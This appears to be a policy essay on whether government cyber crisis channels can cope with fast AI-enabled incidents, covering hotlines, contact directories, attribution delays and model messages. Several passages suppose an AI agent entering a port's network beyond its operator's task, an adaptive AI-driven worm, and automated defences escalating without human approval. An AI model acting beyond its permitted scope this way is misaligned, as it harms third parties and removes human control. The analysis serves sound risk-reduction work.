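# Whether cyber crisis channels can manage ambiguous, machine-speed AI incidents

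## The channels that exist and the incidents they were built for

A crisis channel is any standing means by which governments, or their technical teams, contact each other during an incident. The Washington–Moscow hotline is the most famous, but most are more ordinary, such as a staffed desk, a list of names and email addresses, or an arrangement between two technical offices to share data about malicious software. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. During a cyber incident, officials use such channels to warn the other side, ask whether it is responsible, deny their own responsibility, or ask for help.

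Governments want these channels because computer failures are easy to misread. In 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed around 8.5 million Windows computers. *Calling Out a Cyber Crisis* (Hujanen, Wolbers and van den Berg, 2026) uses the case to show how much damage an accident can do. A ministry that saw only its own crashed computers could have mistaken the failure for an attack. Governments also disagree about how serious a real attack is. The WannaCry outbreak of 2017 spread ransomware, which locks files and demands payment, to hundreds of thousands of systems in more than 150 countries. Britain treated it as a crisis because it disrupted the National Health Service, but the European Union never did.

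Hujanen and colleagues borrow a distinction from crisis research between urgent situations, in which people know what to do but lack the time to do it, and crises, in which they also do not know what would work. Another government may have some of the missing knowledge, and a channel is a way to ask for it. The negotiation expert William Ury, cited in *Modernizing Sino-U.S. Confidence-Building Measures* (Witherspoon, Wichterman and Singh, 2024), listed four things that make decisions in a crisis more dangerous: scarce time, high stakes, missing information and few usable options. A message to the other side is only a partial remedy, because it can bring information and sometimes a new option but also takes time.

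A channel does not prevent anything by itself. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, calls the hotline "simply a conduit", and the declassified messages from the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967 support that description. Moscow and Washington exchanged twenty messages while working towards a ceasefire between the countries they backed. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to reassure the Soviets that he too wanted the fighting to end. Then the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action unless the war stopped within a few hours, and Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. Miller concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse at that one moment.

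*Securing the Signal* (Steins, 2025) describes a bloodier failure in Syria, where American and Russian forces kept a line open to avoid clashes. The Russians warned the Americans to leave a position that was about to come under attack. The Americans replied that they were staying. The Russians received the reply but misread it, attacked anyway and took dozens of casualties.

### Four types of channel

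Diplomats class most of these channels as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps meant to reduce misunderstanding between states. The idea began with Cold War armies, and governments later extended it to computer networks (Dominioni, 2026, *Confidence-building measures*). The main types of channel differ in whom they connect. All of them rest, to varying degrees, on three assumptions: that a known state is behind both the message and the conduct it concerns, that people decide what happens next, and that there are hours to ask and answer questions.

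Governments reserve a hotline for leaders or very senior officials. The first followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had to bargain through ordinary diplomatic channels and some messages took many hours to arrive. The two governments signed an agreement on June 20, 1963, and by August 30 a teletype link, which carried text but not voice, connected Washington and Moscow. Each government had to keep its end running and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a treaty history from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Kennedy (1963) called the agreement a first step against war by accident or miscalculation.

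The 1963 link fits all three assumptions closely. The message comes from the other superpower, its author commands the forces in question, and both leaders have time to read, consult and draft. The Americans proposed the link for a military crisis that moved too fast for normal consultation through embassies, but even Kosygin's threat in 1967 left a few hours to respond. Satellites, fax and, from 2008, email have since sped up transmission, but people still have to read and draft the messages.

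A notification centre works at a lower level, with staff on duty day and night to pass formal notices between governments. The best-known pair are the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, in the State Department in Washington and the Ministry of Defense in Moscow, which the United States and the Soviet Union linked in 1987. In June 2013 the American and Russian presidents extended their use to cyber incidents, so that either side could send a formal inquiry about one of national concern, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the deal. The duty officers do not make the decisions. An officer in one capital sends the question to an officer in the other, who takes it to whichever authority might know the answer and sends back the reply. For more serious cases, the two presidents authorised a secure voice line between the White House's cybersecurity coordinator and the deputy secretary of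 Russia's Security Council.

The centres are used every day, which gives them an advantage over a leaders' hotline. Steins cites these daily exchanges as good practice because regular use keeps a channel working and its staff familiar with it. This routine was already in place when Washington used the centres in 2016 to warn Moscow about election interference. The 2013 agreement also covered more than attacks by states. *Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Vladimir V. Putin* (Obama and Putin, 2013) named criminal and terrorist threats alongside political-military ones. But criminals and terrorists are still people acting with a purpose. And an inquiry is useful only if the government that receives it can find out what happened on its own territory in time for the answer to matter.

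A directory of points of contact is little more than a list of the offices, one or more per state, that other states should write to about cyber incidents. Regional bodies kept such lists first, among them the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which includes both the United States and Russia. The think tank interface considers regional bodies well placed for this work, partly because neighbours on bad terms often belong to the same one. The United Nations opened a worldwide directory on May 9, 2024. According to Dominioni, 92 states had named a contact by that day. *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports that the total has since passed 120. Some of the contacts are diplomats and others are technical staff.

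States deliberately kept the UN directory modest. Dominioni records that delegations raised concerns about adding real-time information-sharing or a way to settle disputes, and that some objected to using the directory to pass political judgement on another state's conduct. States agreed on a voluntary way to send a question to the right office. The sender must already know which country to look up, and the process moves at about the speed of office email. In the first test, UN staff asked the contacts to confirm within 24 hours that a message had arrived. A first simulation exercise followed in March 2025.

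The last type of channel links national computer emergency response teams (CERTs), which handle the technical side of incidents. Hujanen and colleagues point out that "CERT" can refer to a company's own response team as well as the national body that coordinates a country's response. Under the 2013 agreement, US-CERT and its Russian counterpart were to keep exchanging technical data on malicious software that appeared to come from each other's territory. Such data consist largely of indicators of compromise, which are traces that reveal an intrusion, such as an address or a file fingerprint.

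Analysts at both ends of a CERT link can do useful work without knowing who the culprit is. If a server in one country is spreading malware, its address helps defenders whether an intelligence officer or a thief is renting the machine. The link therefore depends least on the assumption of a known state, and heavily on the other two assumptions. Someone has to read the data, decide whether to believe it, and act. Hujanen and colleagues describe this sorting as slow, skilled work by people who face too many alerts, many of them false. Analysts also have no authority to say what a government intended.

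### Three kinds of AI-enabled incident

An AI-enabled incident is a cyber incident in which an AI system carries out a substantial part of the activity, whether or not a person directed it. "Substantial" is open to some interpretation. A break-in qualifies if an AI agent finds the weakness, gets in and picks the next machine, but not if the intruder only used a chatbot to edit one email. An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions on computers with little or no human approval of each step. Its operator is whoever runs it, and may have no connection with the developer that built the underlying model.

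Governments have begun to worry about this in the forum that looks after the UN directory. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary of the forum's July 2026 meeting, reports that delegations described AI as a force multiplier that automates the search for vulnerabilities, speeds up malicious operations and lets less-resourced actors take part. ("ICTs", short for information and communications technologies, is the UN's usual term for cyber.) These are diplomats' characterisations rather than measurements, and they mostly concern people who use AI to do harm. The definition is wider and covers three situations that look alike from outside but call for different messages.

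Suppose software is wiping a port's computers, and the traffic leads back to servers in a neighbouring country. An official in the port's country has a working channel to the neighbour's government.

The neighbour's intelligence service may be running the operation, with AI as its tool. Much of the old design still works in this case, because a state is responsible, even if it hides the fact, and an officer has the authority to stop the operation. But the design's assumption about time fails. If the AI system chooses its own next targets, the damage can spread at software speed while the inquiry passes from a duty officer to a ministry and back. Humans also have less control, since the officer approved the operation but not each step in it. There is still someone for the message to reach, though, and a threat or an offer could still change that person's mind.

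A criminal gang may be behind the attack instead. The assumption about a known state then fails, because the government that receives the question did not carry out the attack. It can truthfully deny responsibility, but that does not help the port. The official needs practical help, such as police visiting a suspect or a hosting company switching off a server, and a message worded as an accusation is a poor way to get it. AI matters here mainly because it increases the number of possible suspects, if the delegations were right that it lowers the skill and money an attacker needs. This case is also not sharply separate from the first. At the July meeting, states reported that government operations, criminal groups and politically motivated hackers were becoming harder to tell apart, and that some governments use proxies so that they can plausibly deny involvement. A gang that a government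 tolerates or occasionally employs falls between the two cases.

The third possibility is that nobody meant to attack the port. A company in the neighbouring country gave an agent an ordinary task, and the agent entered the port's network while carrying it out. This breaks the assumption that people decide what happens next. No officer or gang chose the target, so asking about motive produces no useful answer, and threatening retaliation puts pressure on people who are not directing the attack. The usual delay makes matters worse, as it does when a criminal uses the same tools.

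Crisis channels have long been meant to cover unintended acts. Miller notes that the American paper that led to the 1963 hotline warned that one side could mistake the other's accidents or unauthorised acts for deliberate ones. In 1971 the two powers agreed to use the line to notify each other of military activities, such as missile launches, that might be misunderstood. But a government that fires a missile by mistake generally knows that the missile is its own, so it can say so, and it has a chain of command to question. The government next door to the port may never have heard of the company, and the company may not know where its agent has gone. An official there could sincerely reply "it was not us" and be wrong about what is happening on the country's own servers.

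The operator could also be an intelligence service that loses control of a tool it released on purpose. In that case, the wiping of the port would begin as a state operation against another target and go further than the service's officers wanted. Their government would be guilty of something other than what the port's side is asking about, and it would have to admit to the original operation to explain what happened to the port.

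## Estimating how much time there is and whether anyone will answer

Before writing to the neighboring government, the official in the port's country has to guess how long a reply will take and how much more damage will occur by then. In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts warned in a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation, leaving Washington or Beijing minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. One of the experts, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, fears that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene.

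Jiang concludes that the two militaries need a dedicated hotline for AI incidents. But by the same premise, a hotline may be no use at all if malicious software moves in minutes and governments answer in hours or days. This argument conflates three different times: how long the harm takes to spread, how long the injured government takes to choose a response (above all, whether to retaliate), and how long it takes to send a question and get a usable answer. A channel that is slower than the damage cannot save the port's computers, but it may still be fast enough to stop the port's government from retaliating against the wrong country.

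### How fast the damage spreads

Software that copies itself from machine to machine spreads much like an infection. The number of infected machines doubles at a steady rate until the software starts to run out of fresh machines, and then growth levels off. The logistic formula describes this pattern:

I(t) = N / (1 + (N/I₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/d))

N is the number of vulnerable machines, I₀ the number infected at the start, t the time since then, and d the doubling time early on, when almost every machine is still clean. Rearranging the formula gives the time the outbreak needs to reach a share f of the machines:

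t = d × log₂[ f/(1 − f) × (N/I₀ − 1) ]

Suppose there are 75,000 vulnerable machines, roughly the number that the Slammer worm infected in 2003, and the outbreak starts from one of them. For a share of 90%, f/(1 − f) is 9, and 9 × 74,999 is 674,991, which lies between the 19th and 20th powers of two. So the outbreak needs about 19 doubling times. (The number of infected machines really doubles only 16 times, from 1 to 67,500. The slowdown near the end takes up the rest.)

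| Share of machines infected | Doubling times needed | If a doubling takes one minute | If a doubling takes one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6 | 10 minutes | 10 hours |
| 10% | 13.0 | 13 minutes | 13 hours |
| 50% | 16.2 | 16 minutes | 16 hours |
| 90% | 19.4 | 19 minutes | 19 hours |

Half the time has passed when 1% of the machines are infected, and 750 broken computers scattered over several countries may not yet look like an outbreak to anyone. The size of the vulnerable population matters little, since ten times as many machines would add only 3.3 doubling times. The official needs the doubling time from the technical staff, who can estimate it roughly from two counts. If they know of 200 infected machines at noon and 1,600 at half past, the number has doubled three times, or once every ten minutes. By the formula, the outbreak will reach 90% of 75,000 machines about 87 minutes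 later. The staff will probably have missed many infections, but if they miss a similar share each time, their estimate of the doubling time will still be about right. Their estimate of the time left will be somewhat too long.

The formula assumes that the software can reach every vulnerable machine equally easily, that the pool of such machines is fixed, and that nobody patches or unplugs anything. An AI-driven worm could break the fixed-pool assumption. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available AI models could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it moves from one device to the next. Older worms could not do this, and the Morris worm of 1988 reached about a tenth of all computers on the internet without any way to adapt when defenders responded (Rosen and Kraprayoon,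 2026, *Cyberwar's New Frontier*). A worm that looks for a new way in when the old one fails has a larger pool of potential victims, and patching one vulnerability will not stop it. It may also spread more slowly than Slammer did, because a model has to examine each new machine, whereas Slammer sent every machine the same small packet of data.

The evidence on AI speed mostly concerns the steps before an attack does damage. Rosen and Kraprayoon write that autonomous agents can already do in minutes what would take experts hours, and that human attackers used to need months of reconnaissance. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* cites research in which AI systems wrote working attack code for newly published flaws in as little as 15 minutes. The company sells defences against such attacks, and writing the code is only one step in a break-in. Neither claim provides a doubling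 time, but they suggest that the official will get less warning, because defenders have less time to patch a flaw between its publication and its first use.

Many incidents do not spread this way. A single agent may do all its harm inside the port's network. In that case, the time that matters is how long the agent needs to reach something the port cannot restore, such as its only backup, and only the port's own technicians can estimate that.

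### How long a contact takes to reply

The OSCE and the UN both test their contact lists. The OSCE has run "communication checks" since 2016 and holds two a year. Pleil's *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (2025) reports that contacts get 24 hours to confirm their details in the simple version and 48 hours to work through a complex cross-border incident. Pleil describes the overall response rate as good. In 2023, the OSCE reported that 56 of its 57 member states had named a contact.

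The UN's tests ask contacts only to confirm that a message arrived. Pleil puts the time limit at 48 hours, while Dominioni gives 24 for the first test. The UN held tests in June and December 2024, and 60–70% of contacts replied. A UN official still told delegates that the December test was a success, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025), a record of the session. It may have been a success as a test of whether the directory functions, but for the official at the port, the response rate means that roughly one contact in three may fail to confirm even a routine email within a day or two.

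Writing to more than one person makes a reply more likely. Most states in the UN directory have named both a diplomat and a technician. If each had a 30–40% chance of not replying, independently of the other, the chance that neither would reply would be 9–16%. The real figure is probably higher, since two officials in one capital share the same public holidays and may be waiting for the same superior.

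These hours are all deadlines, so a contact who replies in ten minutes and one who replies in 23 hours both pass the test. UNIDIR (2023) describes such "ping" tests as a way to measure how long a contact takes to respond, and found that only a few of the organisations that keep these lists ran them. The OSCE shares anonymised response times with its members, so an official in a member state could learn how the network as a whole performs but not how quickly a particular neighbour tends to reply.

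A worst case is a reply that arrives exactly at the 24-hour limit. In the example with 75,000 machines, an official who writes at the moment of the first infection gets that reply before 90% of the machines are infected only if the doubling time is longer than 74 minutes. If the official writes when 1% are infected, the doubling time has to be about two and a half hours or more. With a one-minute doubling time, most people would still be drafting the question when the outbreak ended.

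Confirming receipt is also much easier than answering, and the UN's procedure allows for this. A contact who receives a question about an incident should answer at once if possible, or else promise to look into it and estimate how long that will take. The person asking can say how urgent the matter is. An estimate is useful even when the answer is far off, because the official who asked can tell a minister when to expect it.

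Staffing also matters. At the UN forum's July 2026 meeting, Vanuatu's delegate explained that small governments often rely on the same handful of people to run the UN directory, a separate cybercrime network, regional arrangements and links between CERTs. The delegate said confidence comes from knowing what happens when somebody uses a channel and has little to do with the number of channels. Argentina's delegate argued that regular tests would not be enough unless states also trusted the directory enough to use it when needed, according to the United Nations transcript, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. The OSCE's network has had some real use. Pleil records that Kazakhstan used it to request information during an incident, that the Czech Republic used it to warn others about attacks on hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that Germany has used it to share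 reports of major incidents since 2022.

### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The record between the United States and China is worse, though rarely because they lack a direct line. The two governments set up a secure phone link for their presidents in 1998, a defence telephone link in 2008 and a hotline on cybercrime in 2016. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, describe six tense episodes in which Washington tried to reach Beijing, and what happened in each.

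After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Bill Clinton's call for several days. When a US Navy EP-3 intelligence aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador. In 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone, and its crew acknowledged radio messages asking for it back but then ignored them. During Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, the US defence secretary and top general could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had entered American airspace, China's defence minister refused the US defence secretary's call, and the ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

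The exception came in the autumn of 2020, when Chinese officials feared that President Donald Trump might start a military crisis before the election, and General Mark Milley used the defence link to reassure his Chinese counterpart. Freeman and McFarland chose their six episodes to illustrate a problem, and six are too few to establish when Beijing will answer. It may answer when it fears an attack and the caller offers reassurance, and refuse when the caller has a complaint. If so, an American official asking about malware on Chinese servers should expect a repeat of the balloon episode. But Clinton's call in 1999 also went unanswered, though he was calling about an American mistake.

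One explanation for China's silence is that its leaders think hotlines encourage American risk-taking. On this view, American forces will patrol closer to China's coast if they know a phone call can smooth over a collision, and agreeing to rules for such encounters would make Beijing seem to accept the patrols as legitimate. Chinese strategists also write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick conversation might waste.

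Freeman and McFarland think that negotiating over crisis channels helps with routine contact and with repairing relations after a crisis, and they do not conclude that Washington should give up on the channels. They do think officials should stop expecting a fast answer during a crisis. They suggest adding channels that Beijing is less likely to suspend, such as quiet regular meetings between designated officials and talks among retired officers and scholars. The Pentagon had learned of Chinese fears through informal contacts of this kind before the 2020 call.

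The seatbelt argument concerns deliberate risk-taking, so it is also weaker when nobody intended the incident. A hotline cannot embolden a company that does not know where its agent has gone, and asking about that agent does not require Beijing to accept American patrols. Jiang, a Chinese scholar, favours a military hotline for AI incidents, so Chinese opinion is not uniform. The objection still has some merit, because a government that expects to explain accidents away might release less reliable agents. According to Freeman and McFarland, Beijing has also often negotiated new channels after a crisis and then left them unused in the next one, so the agreement of September 2026 is weak evidence that anyone will answer.

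Another reason for the silence lies in the Chinese system rather than in hotlines. Officials below the top have little authority to decide, and they risk accusations of foreign influence if they deal directly with another government. Freeman and McFarland think that nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the leadership has settled on a position, which can take days or longer. Silence is therefore weak evidence of guilt, because an innocent government organised this way would also be silent. Freeman and McFarland pass on a suggestion from the risk researcher Christian Ruhl for a text-based channel on which a junior officer could acknowledge a message without formally replying. The acknowledgement would show that the message had arrived but, like the one from the sailors who seized the drone in 2016, would not answer it.

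### How long a government takes to retaliate

The ordinary channels are too slow to stop fast malware, and some of them may not respond at all. This makes the speed-mismatch argument look strong so far, but it assumes that a channel has to act faster than the malware. Defenders of crisis channels can reply that their main purpose is to prevent a mistaken retaliation. Before retaliating, a government has to work out what happened, decide whom to blame, choose a response and get it approved, which has usually taken days or weeks. Even the 12-hour wait in 2001 would fit within that time. The port's computers might be lost by evening, while the decision about the neighbour was still a week away.

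Past incidents give some support for this. According to an article in Just Security, states compete constantly in cyberspace but typically keep their operations below the threshold of serious escalation. Pleil notes that no known operation in which one attacker posed as another, or borrowed another's tools, has escalated a conflict. Even very destructive operations have not brought a quick military reply. Iran did not respond with armed force when the Stuxnet malware destroyed centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant. Nor did Western countries when NotPetya, which their governments blamed on Russia, paralysed some of their companies and caused billions of dollars in losses worldwide in 2017.

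In October 2025, officials, infrastructure operators, company staff and academics in Singapore took part in a tabletop exercise about AI-enabled attacks. The scenario began with a break-in at one company and grew into disruption of essential services. Huang (2026), in *Responding to AI-Enabled Cybercrime*, reports that participants first worked out who had the authority to decide what. They put containing the damage and keeping the public's confidence well ahead of naming an attacker, which they treated as a policy choice. They brought in outside bodies once the evidence had accumulated or the harm had spread beyond one organisation, but not on early technical warning signs alone.

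The exercise suggests that people do not rush to blame a foreign state just because an attack is fast. It is weaker evidence about retaliation, because the organisers built the scenario around crime and "escalation" in Huang's account means bringing more people into the decision. Players facing a nuclear-armed rival during a military standoff might behave differently. The players also thought that AI would put pressure on their judgement. If an incident can grow more quickly, people have less time to become confident before they must decide.

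The historical record has a similar limit, because it reflects human restraint. Operations stayed below the threshold partly because their planners meant them to. If a company's agent gets into a port's control systems by accident, no one has planned to keep the damage below that threshold, and it may exceed what any intelligence service would have approved. The record also doesn't show that channels produced the restraint. None of the crises in which Beijing failed to answer led to fighting, so Washington and Beijing can evidently hold back for days without speaking to each other. That is reassuring about how much time leaders have to decide, but it makes the channel look less essential.

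How long leaders have to decide also depends on the situation. Kosygin's threat in 1967 left Johnson a few hours, because a war was already under way and the Soviet Union was ready to join it. If software disables part of a nuclear command network, leaders may fear losing the ability to respond and feel that they have only minutes. The American and Chinese experts had incidents like this in mind. If a port's computers are wiped in peacetime, leaders are far more likely to have days, and an official who treats every fast-moving incident as a matter of minutes may create needless urgency.

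### When defences respond by themselves

All this assumes that a person decides how to respond, but defenders have good reasons to automate some of those decisions. Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* gives the example of an electricity network, where a system may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop a failure from spreading. No human could approve that in time. The paper warns that escalation, traditionally a human decision, may now happen automatically as systems block traffic, reroute it or deceive an intruder.

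The danger depends on where the effects fall. A system that disconnects the port's own substation harms nobody abroad. If it blocks all traffic from the neighbouring country, it may cut off a hospital or a bank there that had nothing to do with the attack. If it breaks into and shuts down the server that seems to be the source of the attack, the neighbour's government may see this as a foreign attack on its territory. In Jiang's scenario, which starts at this point, one country's defensive AI responds to something suspicious, and the other side mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before finding out what happened. If the other side's defences are automated too, the two sides could exchange several rounds of attacks before a duty officer has read the first message.

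Governments are interested in using AI for this more aggressive kind of defence. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the United States promised to adopt AI agents that can scale "network defense and disruption". Kraprayoon and Ee note this pledge in *When AI runs the operations* and interpret it as a shift from AI as a security tool towards autonomous agents that both defend and attack. The pledge still falls short of allowing a machine to retaliate against a foreign government without human approval, but it makes it harder to assume that the decision clock will always run at human speed.

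A government can also shorten the time for a decision without any AI, by approving a response in advance. It might instruct its cyber forces to disable any foreign server that attacks the electricity grid. Officials then make the decision months before the incident, and when the attack comes there is no deliberation for a message to influence. The counter-argument fails for that first response. The two governments could still use a channel beforehand to explain which acts would trigger an automatic response, and afterwards to prevent a further round. Jiang imagines one government telling the other that an AI system's action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Such a message can help only if someone on the other side has the authority to pause the response and can do so quickly.

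The proposals that Jiang and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution published in September 2026 would directly protect the time people have to decide. Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command and communications systems or its strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants a ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems, protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without a shared definition, each government could use the term for different arrangements. A person with an hour to examine the evidence and a person with five seconds to approve a machine's recommendation could both count as being in control, but only the first has time to wait for a reply from the other capital.

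The new proposals have some precedent in the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The proposals also cover cyberattacks, but Sisson's rule would apply only to attacks on particularly sensitive targets. A defensive system that blocked or rerouted a neighbour's ordinary traffic would probably fall outside it.

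## Saying something useful before the attacker is known

If the port's government has days before it must decide whether to retaliate, it can use them to find out who wiped its computers. But officials rarely determine who is responsible, which they call attribution, in time for a first message. In five well-known cases, governments took between three weeks and almost eight months to name a state. An official writing on the first day therefore needs a message that will be true whoever was behind the attack.

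### Three judgements about responsibility

Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016), distinguishes between the machine an attack came from, the person who launched it, and the party ultimately to blame. He invents a case to show how far apart these can be. A US military computer in San Francisco is attacked from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George, who is controlling Karen's computer from Greece, is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian criminal group. The group's leader recently had dinner with a friend in the Russian security service, who complained about some activity at the San Francisco site, but neither man mentioned hacking. An investigator could establish all of this and still not know whether to blame Russia.

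Finding the attacker's machine is slow because attackers route their traffic through other people's computers, and the victim's records show only the last one. Investigators identify the internet provider behind its address, subpoena the customer's name, and search the customer's computer for traces of the machine before it, then repeat the process for that machine. The provider may have kept its records only briefly, or may share one address among many customers. If the next computer is abroad, investigators have to ask another government for help or break in themselves.

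Tracing an attack from an address to a person can take years. In June 2018, American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over WannaCry and a 2014 attack on the film company Sony Pictures. They traced him through email and social media accounts, aliases and shared code, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*. According to the department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya in October 2020, more than three years after it spread. In both cases, the U.S. government had publicly identified the state responsible long before it named the individuals.

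Naming a state is partly a political decision. Josep Borrell, then the European Union's foreign policy chief, pointed out in 2022 that an attack from Russian territory is not the same as an attack by the Russian government, according to Atalayar's *EU accuses Russia of launching cyber-attack an hour before invading Ukraine*. When Britain blamed Russia for NotPetya, its National Cyber Security Centre first assessed that the Russian military was almost certainly responsible. Ministers then considered this assessment together with "the broader context" and judged that the Kremlin was to blame, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*.

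Someone first has to establish whether the failure was an attack and, if so, how serious it was. Australia's first online census crashed within hours of opening in 2016, and officials speculated about a foreign government. Egan and Nie (2026), in *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening*, recount that a months-long investigation found a badly built system and an amateur attack. If an AI agent was involved, investigators also need to learn what its operator told it to do.

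### How long governments have taken

Attribution latency is the time between an incident and a government's statement of who did it. The table uses the governments' own statements. Besides WannaCry and NotPetya, it covers the attack on Sony that disabled thousands of computers, a spying campaign that reached US government networks through software from the firm SolarWinds, and an attack on the satellite internet company Viasat about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

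| Incident | Count starts | Statement | Whom it named | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds (tentative) | 14 December 2020 | 5 January 2021, US | An actor "likely Russian in origin" | 22 days |
| Sony Pictures | Late November 2014 | 19 December 2014, US | North Korean government | Under 4 weeks |
| Viasat | 24 February 2022 | 10 May 2022, UK, EU, US and others | Russia | 75 days |
| SolarWinds (formal) | 14 December 2020 | 15 April 2021, US | Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR | 122 days |
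| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | 19 December 2017, US | North Korean government | 221 days |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 15 February 2018, UK | Russian military | 233 days |

The Sony figure is approximate because the FBI dates the attack only to late November (U.S. Department of Justice, *Update in Sony Investigation*). The SolarWinds count begins with an emergency order to disconnect the software from federal networks, because the spies had been inside for some time before anyone noticed. The Viasat dates come from the UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion*. *UK blames Russian military for 'NotPetya' cyber-attack* (Thuburn, 2018) confirms the day of the British accusation.

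Governments often know, or strongly suspect, more than they announce. The National Security Agency had reportedly linked WannaCry to North Korea by June 2017, a month after the outbreak, and British officials publicly blamed North Korea in October, according to The Hill's *WH*. The United States did the same in December. When reporters at a White House briefing asked whether it had been too slow, Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, replied that being right mattered more than being fast, and that a mistake would have hurt the United States more than a quicker answer could have helped it.

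The table therefore overstates how long an official would have to wait before sharing a suspicion in private. But it may understate how long investigators would need to identify an unfamiliar attacker, because all five cases ended with a familiar suspect. Lin notes that the Sony attribution reportedly drew on monitoring equipment that the United States had already placed in networks an adversary might use. No such equipment will be in place to trace an unknown company whose AI agent has strayed into a port's systems.

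### Solar Sunrise

In February 1998, intruders broke into at least 11 unclassified American military systems while the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Gulf in a dispute with Iraq over weapons inspections. They reached logistics, administration and accounting systems that the military needed to deploy its forces. The evidence pointed to Iraq. Investigators traced some of the traffic to Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, called it the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had yet seen, according to the National Security Archive (2023).

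The investigators, who called the case Solar Sunrise, obtained a court order to intercept data, and on 25 February they searched two homes in California. According to an FBI record in the National Security Archive, the two teenage suspects confessed in front of their parents and told the agents about a third teenager, in Israel.

The facts that had pointed to Iraq were accurate, since traffic did pass through Emirnet and the intrusions did coincide with the deployment. The mistake would have been to blame a state because of a machine, without knowing who was using it. If Washington had accused Baghdad in the first week, it would have blamed the wrong country during a military build-up. But it could safely have asked the Emirates to preserve Emirnet's records, because that request made sense whether the intruder was an Iraqi officer or a Californian teenager.

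Solar Sunrise supports waiting to name a culprit, but not staying silent in the meantime. Investigators had classified the case as secret from its early stages, yet a fairly detailed account appeared in a technical publication on 13 February, according to the FBI's *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), a memo to its field offices. If a government keeps quiet, the country it suspects may learn of the suspicion from the press. The US government was also lucky that two of the culprits lived in the United States, where investigators could use a search warrant.

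### What to say after an hour, a day and a week

An official can report effects using only what the victim can see. To ask a question, the official needs some reason to think the other government might know the answer. A request for help should name a machine or an account that the other side can act on. A statement of confidence needs analysts who will stand behind it, and an accusation needs a judgement about which state is responsible and a political decision to voice it. Officials get into trouble when they phrase one of these as another. For example, the other government will read the question "Why is your server attacking our port?" as an accusation.

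After an hour, the port's government may know only that computers are failing. Even a bare report of that is worth sending. Jeanette Manfra, a senior American cybersecurity official, recalled at the WannaCry briefing that Washington first learned that something was wrong from partners in the Asia-Pacific region and then from Europe. Their reports gave it time to prepare. By nine that evening she had more than 30 companies on calls, and her department then worked through the night to issue a technical alert for defenders. Nobody needed to know about North Korea for any of this. The port's official might write:

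> At 14:10 UTC today, software began erasing files on computers at our main port. We do not know the cause and are not attributing it to anyone. Some of the traffic comes from the address below, in your country, and we have blocked it. Please confirm receipt and tell us whether you are seeing anything similar. We will write again by 18:00 UTC.

The sender is vouching for the time and the address, and promising to write again at 18:00 even if there is no news. The message also limits what ministers can say elsewhere, since it will look dishonest if one of them blames the neighbour on television that evening. It contains no promise to hold back from other responses. The official could add one, but only after checking with the military and intelligence services, which may already have begun a response.

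After a day, technicians may have identified one machine with some certainty. The official can now ask for specific help, and should do so quickly because providers delete their records:

> The server at the address below has been sending the erasing software to our port since 14:05 UTC yesterday. Please have it disconnected without deleting anything, and ask the company that rents it out to keep its payment and login records. If the server was using a commercial AI service, please ask the developer to keep the account's logs. Do any of your authorities know of an activity, authorised or not, that could explain this? We have not concluded that your government is responsible. Our police will send a formal request tomorrow.

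The words "authorised or not" make it easier for the neighbour to admit that a company has lost track of its agent, or that the neighbour's own intelligence service has made a mistake. The sender is now committed to the police request and to sharing enough technical evidence for the neighbour to check the claim. It has also asked the neighbour to help. If the sender retaliates before the neighbour has had a reasonable time to investigate, the neighbour has little reason to help with the next incident.

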